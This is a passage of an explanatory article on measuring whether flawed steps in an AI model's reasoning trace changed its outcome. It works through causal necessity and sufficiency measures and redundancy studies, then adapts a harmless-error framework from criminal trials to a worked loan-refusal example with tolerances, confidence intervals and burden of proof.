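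They also have some evidence that $S$ adds information. They used high- and low-scoring steps to find a direction in the activations that controls whether the model uses a step. In two tests, pushing along that direction changed the answer in 38.0% and 62.5% of cases when they chose the steps by both measures, compared with 10.0% and 41.6% when they used $N$ alone.

The score has drawbacks for judging a particular flaw. Because the model answers right after the step, the score doesn't count any support that comes later. If F came before V, F would score about 0.73 and look decisive, even though the model would have gone on to find a sound reason for the same answer. The altered context also contains wrong numbers instead of gaps, so a low $S$ may mean only that the model used those numbers instead of the step. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model disregards a correct check and follows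 the altered lines above it. It's best to report $N$ and $S$ separately, with their signs, because the average doesn't show whether the step made the answer more or less likely.

### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt three measures from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- The probability of necessity concerns runs that reached the right answer with the step. It is the chance that they would have missed it if a wrong step had replaced the original and the model had rewritten everything after it.
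- The probability of sufficiency concerns runs that missed the right answer with other reasoning. It is the chance that they would have reached it with this reasoning, which Yu and colleagues take to be the whole chain.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the chance that the model would reach the right answer with the original step and miss it with the replacement.

An assessor can apply the same measures to any outcome, such as the rejected claim, and to a single step.

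Nobody can count the PNS directly, because each run either contains the step or doesn't. If the answer appears with probability $p_1$ with the step and $p_0$ without it, those rates give only a range:

$$\max(0,\,p_1-p_0) \;\leq\; \text{PNS} \;\leq\; \min(p_1,\,1-p_0)$$

For F with V present, that range is 0.01 to 0.06. Getting a single figure requires further assumptions. Yu and colleagues assume exogeneity, meaning that each step depends only on the question and the earlier steps. This is reasonable if the assessor controls the whole prompt, but not if, for example, the company updates the model between runs.

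They also need one of two other conditions. The first is monotonicity, which means that putting in a wrong step never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Slips that cancel each other out violate this condition. Under monotonicity, the PNS is $p_1 - p_0$, or 0.01 here. The second condition is that the original chain always gives the right answer, which makes the PNS $1 - p_0$. In practice, Yu and colleagues treat a chain as meeting this condition if it produced the right answer when they ran it. For F, that formula gives 0.06 instead of 0.01, because it counts failures that would have happened anyway as effects of the missing step.

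Under exogeneity and monotonicity, Pearl's formulas give very different results for F depending on whether V stays in the trace:

| Measure for F | Formula | V present | V removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | $(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | $(p_1-p_0)/(1-p_0)$ | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Both (PNS) | $p_1-p_0$ | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Zhao and colleagues object that Yu and colleagues measure each step only with the earlier steps unchanged. If V came before F, Yu and colleagues' method would therefore give figures only for the case where V is present. Anyone who reports a probability of necessity should also state which other reasons stayed in the trace.

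### Why single edits often do nothing

Long traces often contain backup support for an answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that more than 90% of individual steps could be deleted without changing the answer that a judge model drew from the trace. This held for all four models tested and at every level of difficulty.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested four edits to single steps in mathematical traces. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or swapped its activations for averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these edits meaningfully changed whether the model got the right answer. They attribute this to redundancy, which lets the model recover the answer from other steps.

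They therefore removed steps cumulatively. They first took out lines that gave away the answer and cut each trace at the point where the model could already answer correctly. Then they removed one step after another, restoring a step if the model no longer answered correctly at least four times out of five, or if the remaining text became too unlikely for the model to have written. The remaining core averaged between 18% and 31% of the steps in the shortened trace, depending on the model and the test. Removing steps in random order left a slightly larger core, at 22% to 33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, did worse than random order when it read the trace and chose which steps to remove first, leaving a core of 31% to 43%.

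A core is sufficient and stops being so if any step is removed, so each of its steps passes the NESS test, except those kept only to make the text likely. But a trace can have several cores. In the insurance example, removing F first leaves V as the core, and removing V first leaves F. An assessor can repeat the process in several random orders. If F is in every core, it is necessary. If F is in only some, it is one of several alternative supports, and if it is in none, it is probably idle.

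Pruning can also make the remaining steps look more important. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced steps in traces for ten questions, had the model redo the reasoning from there, and removed the steps with a low PNS. The average PNS rose from 0.41 to 0.88, and the lowest from 0.21 to 0.67. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing low scores raises the average. The remaining steps may also have become more necessary because pruning removed their backups. The study doesn't separate the two effects, and ten questions are too few to show how common either is.

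Most of this evidence comes from traces with right answers, but wrong answers can have redundant support too. *APR* (2026), which judges redundancy by when the answer stops changing, classed 42.5% of the reasoning as redundant in traces with wrong answers and 39.8% in traces with right ones. Correcting one line may therefore leave a wrong answer in place because other lines support it.

### Many small errors

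Errors can also be harmless separately but decisive together, as the withheld evidence was in *Kyles*. Suppose a model scores grant applications out of 100 and awards a grant for 65 points or more. An applicant deserves 70, but the model makes four errors that each lower her score by three points, so she gets 58 and no grant. Correcting any one error would raise her score only to 61. With only one error, she would have scored 67 and received the grant. But any two errors are enough to bring her below 65, so all four pass the NESS test.

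A workable order of testing is as follows:

1. Correct each error separately. Here, the model still refuses the grant every time.
2. Correct all the errors together. The score rises to 70 and the applicant gets the grant, so the slips mattered as a group.
3. Correct half of them, then the other half. If one half changes the outcome, divide that half again and continue.
4. If neither half changes it, keep one half corrected and add corrections from the other. Correcting two slips gives 64, and a third brings the score to 67, which is enough.
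5. Undo each correction in the successful group to check that it's needed. Here, undoing any of the three takes the score back to 64.

Halving takes at most 11 tests in this example. Trying every combination of the four errors would take only 15, but with 16 errors it would take 65,535. Halving finds one group of corrections that is enough, though there may be others. Here any three corrections are enough, so the assessor shouldn't conclude that the three errors she happened to find mattered and the fourth didn't.

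In 1943, the economist Robert Dorfman proposed mixing soldiers' blood samples to screen for syphilis, so that one negative result could clear a whole group. An unchanged outcome doesn't clear a group of reasoning errors in the same way, because correcting two errors that push in opposite directions can leave the outcome unchanged. The assessor should therefore start by testing each error separately if she can. If a trace has too many errors for that, she can use a dependency graph to treat a false line and everything derived from it as one error.

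Group tests also help when each error has a real but small effect. An assessor can't reliably detect a change of three percentage points in 100 runs, but ten errors that each add three points would together add about 30 if their effects are additive.

If correcting every error leaves the outcome unchanged, a sound reason like V may be supporting it. That is enough to defend this outcome under *Mt. Healthy*. To find out whether the same errors could decide another case, the assessor has to put them back, remove the sound reason, and run the model again.

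## A worked assessment: threshold, number of runs and verdict

Rerunning a model with and without a flawed step gives an assessor two percentages. She still has to decide whether the gap between them is big enough to matter and whether chance could have produced it. *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors* (Edwards, 2024) sets out a way to make both decisions for criminal trials, and the method works at least as well for a model.

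### Harmless error as a hypothesis

Edwards measures the harm from an error as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{harm} = P(G \mid \text{actual}) - P(G \mid \text{hypothetical})$$

Here $G$ is a guilty verdict, the actual trial is the one with the error, and the hypothetical trial is the same one without it. The first probability can be below 1 even though the jury convicted, because another jury might have acquitted after hearing the same flawed trial.

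He then sets a tolerance, $T$, and calls an error harmful only if the harm exceeds it. A prosecutor who has to prove an error harmless must show that the harm is no more than $T$, while a prisoner who has to prove it harmful must show that the harm is greater than $T$. If the evidence fits both possibilities, the side with the burden of proof loses, so failing to prove an error harmless doesn't prove that it was harmful.

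Measuring the difference in probability avoids counting a small effect while ignoring a larger one. If courts ordered a new trial only when an error changed which verdict was more likely, a defendant whose chance of acquittal fell from 51 to 49 percent would get one, but a defendant whose chance fell from 75 to 55 percent would not.

### How well judges estimate harm

Edwards wants courts to measure harm because he thinks judges estimate it badly. He cites a study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, in which judges and juries agreed in 78 percent of 3,567 criminal trials. In 19 percent the judge would have convicted and the jury acquitted, while the reverse happened in 3 percent. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, a later study by Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues, found 75 percent agreement. It also found that judges convicted more often than juries when the evidence was of middling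 strength, which is when an error is most likely to matter.

These figures are weaker evidence than Edwards suggests. As *Decisionmaking About General Damages* explains, Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges how they themselves would have decided the cases. A judge who would have convicted might still have correctly predicted that the jury would acquit. Nobody asked the judges what difference an error had made.

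The Supreme Court was the sixth court to consider whether the error in *Brecht* was harmful, and each court had disagreed with the one before. Edwards also cites Jason Solomon's study of 263 federal appeal opinions, fewer than a fifth of which used any test for harm. Hindsight probably makes these judgments less reliable, because a judge who knows that the jury convicted will tend to see the conviction as inevitable. An assessor who has already read a model's refusal may see the refusal as inevitable in the same way.

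In *Measuring Fairness*, Edwards (2026) tried the method on real cases. Survey respondents read a summary of a trial with or without the error and chose a verdict or sentence. A mathematical model of jury deliberation then converted their individual choices into the chance of each outcome. He used a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

| Case | Error | Estimated harm (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
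| *Porter v. McCollum* | Lawyer left out the defendant's war service and abusive childhood | 30.4 ± 7.1 | Harmful |
| *Arizona v. Fulminante* | Coerced confession | 8.6 ± 7.3 | Inconclusive, so the state loses |
| *Hopkins v. Cockrell* | Confession that police obtained by a trick | −1.0 ± 1.1 | Harmless |

For Porter, the harm is a higher chance of a death sentence, and for the other two it is a higher chance of conviction. The method agreed with the appeal courts in every case that allowed a comparison. This gives the method some support, but it also counts against the claim that judges are bad at deciding whether an error changed the outcome. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in three of the six cases that Edwards discusses in detail, the survey was inconclusive and the matching result came from the burden of proof.

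### Preparing the loan case

Suppose a lender's model assesses a loan applicant who takes home $2,150 a month from one job and $640 from another, for a total of $2,790. In its trace, the model gives the total as $2,690, weighs that figure against his debts and short employment history, and recommends refusal. The lender has no fixed income limit, so nobody can tell from its policy whether the missing $100 mattered. All the counts below are invented.

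Before running anything, the assessor sets a tolerance of 5 percentage points. She will treat the slip as harmless if it raised the chance of refusal by no more than that. She also decides to count an offer of a smaller loan as an approval and to repeat any run that stops before reaching a recommendation.

Next she looks for flaws that reruns can't clear. She checks that the model assessed the right person for the right loan, that the trace doesn't use a forbidden ground such as race, and that she has the full prompt and the same version of the model. She finds no such flaw. If the lender's letter to the applicant gave his income as $2,690, the lender should correct it whatever the reruns show.

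She then asks the model for a recommendation with no reasoning, which is the question-only control described earlier. It refuses 70 times out of 100, so reasoning could still change the answer.

Finally, she cuts the trace just after the total and makes two versions, one with $2,690 and one with $2,790. The model finishes each version 400 times. She alternates between the two so any change on the company's servers affects both equally. In the corrected runs, she also checks whether the wrong total comes back, which would show the resilience that Macar and colleagues measured.

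### What 400 runs show

The model refuses 372 times with the wrong total and 360 times with the right one, or 93 and 90 percent. The difference is 3 points. The usual formula for a 95 percent interval around a difference is

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n_0}}$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the refusal rates with the wrong and the right total, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of runs. In this case it gives

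$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{400} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{400}} \approx 0.03 \pm 0.039$$

or about −0.9 to 6.9 points.

The interval includes zero, so by a test of difference the assessor hasn't shown that the slip had any effect. She hasn't shown that it was harmless either, because a test of equivalence requires the whole interval to lie within the tolerance, and the slip could have added as much as 6.9 points, which is outside it.

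A small enough test will almost always show no significant difference, even when the effect is large. With 20 runs of each version and the same refusal rates, the interval would run from about −14 to 20 points. Many reports would report only "no significant difference", and readers would take that to mean that the slip was harmless.

A full equivalence test has two limits, here −5 and 5. Only the upper one matters to the applicant, since a negative number would mean the slip had helped him. For one-sided claims like this, Edwards uses a 90 percent interval, which leaves a 5 percent chance of error on the side that matters. The 90 percent interval here is about −0.2 to 6.2, so the verdict is the same.

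The verdict now depends on who has the burden of proof. If the lender must prove the slip harmless, it has failed and must decide the application again. If the applicant must prove that the slip did more harm than the tolerance allows, he has failed and the refusal stands.

### What 1,600 runs show

Suppose the assessor had planned to add 1,200 runs of each version if the first 400 were inconclusive, and the rates stay the same.

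| | 400 runs each | 1,600 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the wrong total | 372 | 1,488 |
| Refusals with the right total | 360 | 1,440 |
| Difference | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 95 percent interval | −0.9 to 6.9 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| Has she shown an effect? | No | Yes |
| Has she shown that it is within 5 points? | No | Yes |
| If the lender has the burden | Decide again | Refusal stands |
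| If the applicant has the burden | Refusal stands | Refusal stands |

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the width of the interval. The slip made refusal more likely, but by less than the tolerance. A test for difference alone would now be misleading, because "a significant effect" sounds like a reason to overturn the refusal.

The lender looked at the results twice, so it had two chances to pass. If the true effect were exactly at the tolerance of 5 points, a 95 percent interval would fall below it by chance about 2.5 percent of the time at each look. With two looks, the lender would wrongly clear the slip at most 5 percent of the time, which is acceptable. Checking after every 50 runs and stopping at the first favourable interval would make that mistake much more likely.

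The lender was also fairly lucky. If the true effect is 3 points, 1,600 runs of each version will produce an interval below 5 only about half the time. The number of runs needed for an 80 percent chance is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\right]}{(T-d)^2}$$

for each version, where $d$ is the true difference. With a true difference of 3 points, that comes to about 3,040 runs. If the slip had no effect and the model refused 93 percent of the time either way, about 410 would do. So 400 was a sensible first batch for a lender that expected the slip to make no difference. As the true effect approaches the tolerance, the number of runs grows without limit, and some cases will remain inconclusive however long the assessor continues.

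### Sixty runs without a change

Small tests are most tempting when the outcome never changes. Suppose an assessor corrects a line, reruns the model 60 times, and gets 60 refusals. Because the refusal rate is exactly 100 percent, the formula for the interval wrongly gives zero uncertainty, as it would after three refusals in three runs.

She can instead ask how high the true approval rate could be without making 60 refusals in a row very surprising. If the model approves with probability $p$, the chance of no approvals in 60 runs is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

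$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

A model that approves 4.9 percent of the time would refuse 60 times in a row in one test out of twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this rate, giving 5 percent here.

This also limits how much harm the flaw could have done. The approval rate with the flaw in place can't be below 0 percent, so correcting the flaw can't have raised the approval rate by more than its value after correction. Sixty refusals in a row are therefore just enough for a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Twenty in a row would still be consistent with an approval rate of about 14 percent, and a tolerance of 1 point would require 299.

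### Who should have to prove it

Edwards suggests putting the burden of proof on whichever side was better placed to prevent the error, which for the loan is clearly the lender. Requiring the lender to prove the error harmless, as prosecutors must under *Chapman*, also gives it a reason to run enough tests. If the applicant had to prove harm, the lender would benefit from keeping poor records and running few tests.

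The lender has reasonable replies. Long traces often contain slips, and proving each one harmless could cost more than a small loan is worth. A lender that has to defend every line might stop keeping traces, or choose a model that doesn't show them, which would leave applicants worse off. Decisions also need to become final at some point. Someone who challenges a refusal three years later, after the model has been withdrawn, is asking the lender to prove something it no longer can.

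The lender should still bear the burden of proof when an applicant complains promptly, and deleting the trace should count against the lender. The lender can limit the cost by correcting the sum and deciding again whenever that is cheaper than testing. After a long delay, the case for making the applicant prove harm is stronger, provided that the lender told him at the time how to challenge the decision.

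Who bears the burden of proof should depend on the claim. An engineer who wants to retrain the model because she says arithmetic slips are causing wrongful refusals should have to show that they are. The inconclusive result from 400 runs would be enough to reopen one man's application but not enough to support her diagnosis.

### How much harm to tolerate

Edwards proposes a tolerance of 10 points, reasoning that a jury needs to be about 90 percent certain to convict, so up to 10 percent doubt is acceptable. This confuses doubt about a defendant's guilt with a change in his chance of conviction. An error could add 10 points to that chance whether the evidence was strong or weak. His figure and the 5 points in the loan case are both best treated as conventions.

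Edwards adds that the tolerance could depend on the sentence, allowing more than 10 points for minor offences and less for the death penalty. The same idea makes sense for AI. A 5-point change in the chance of recommending the wrong film hardly matters, but few patients would accept a 5-point change in the chance that a model recommends unnecessary surgery.

A very small tolerance has practical drawbacks. If the slip had no effect, showing that to within 1 point instead of 5 would take 25 times as many runs, and serious decisions are often the hardest to rerun. Rewording a line can also change the refusal rate by a point or two, so edits that nobody would call errors would fail a very strict test.

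When the stakes are high, errors in either direction can cause harm. If a model is advising on whether to delay the release of a medical device, wrongly recommending delay keeps the device from patients, and wrongly recommending release may injure them. The assessor can set separate tolerances for flaws that made a recommendation to delay more likely and flaws that made it less likely.

The tolerance also has to apply to the final decision. If the lender runs the model five times and follows the majority, refusal rates of 93 and 90 percent become about 99.7 and 99.1 percent, and the 3-point difference shrinks to about half a point. Near an even split, majority voting widens the difference, so rates of 53 and 50 percent become about 55.6 and 50 percent. Edwards found the same widening with juries. In one case, a change in the judge's instructions raised the share of individual jurors favouring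 conviction from 64 to 76 percent, and by his estimate raised the chance of conviction from about 62 to 83 percent.

A harm that is tolerable in one decision may not be tolerable across many. If similar slips added 3 percentage points to the chance of refusal for 10,000 applicants, about 300 more would be refused loans. No single applicant could prove harm above the tolerance, but the lender would have good reason to fix the arithmetic.

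### What to report

Another assessor should be able to repeat the test and disagree with the verdict. For that, the report needs:

- the flawed line word for word, the correction, and the evidence that the line is wrong
- the outcome under test, and how the assessor counted unclear answers
- the model version, settings and full prompt, and the point where she cut the trace
- the tolerance, the reason for it, and the date she set it
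- which side had the burden of proof, and why
- any flaw that reruns can't clear, and the result with no reasoning
- the planned and actual number of runs, including any she discarded
- the raw counts for each version, the difference, and the interval with the method used
- any other reasons for the outcome that stayed in the trace, and how often the flaw came back
- the verdict, with the size of the effect stated separately from whether it is tolerable

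After 1,600 runs of each version, the verdict on the loan could read: "The wrong total raised the chance of refusal by about 3 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.1 to 4.9). This is within the 5-point limit set before testing, so the refusal stands. The lender must correct the income figure in its records." It would be false to write that the wrong total "had no effect."

### Common mistakes

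One easy mistake is to treat the original answer as certain. An assessor who ran only the corrected version of the loan trace would find 90 percent refusals and report that the slip added 10 points to the refusal rate, which is twice the tolerance. The slip actually added about 3 points.

| Mistake | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
| Treating the original answer as certain | The report has no runs with the flaw left in |
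| Taking "no significant difference" to mean harmless | It gives no upper limit for the harm |
| Taking "significant" to mean harmful | It gives no tolerance |
| Choosing the tolerance afterwards | The tolerance is just outside the interval, and nothing shows when the assessor set it |
| Stopping when the result looks good | The number of runs is odd, such as 1,137, with no explanation |
| Repeating a run that can't vary | Every continuation is identical, word for word |
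| Leaving the error in later lines | The wrong figure appears in the supplied text of the corrected version |
| Counting broken output as a changed answer | Many of the "changed" answers turn out to be unfinished or garbled |
| Using the usual formula when nothing changed | The interval has no width |

An assessor might try five wordings of the correction and report only the one with the smallest effect, and no one could tell from her report. The lender can guard against this by giving the applicant, or someone independent, a dated copy of the test plan before the first run.
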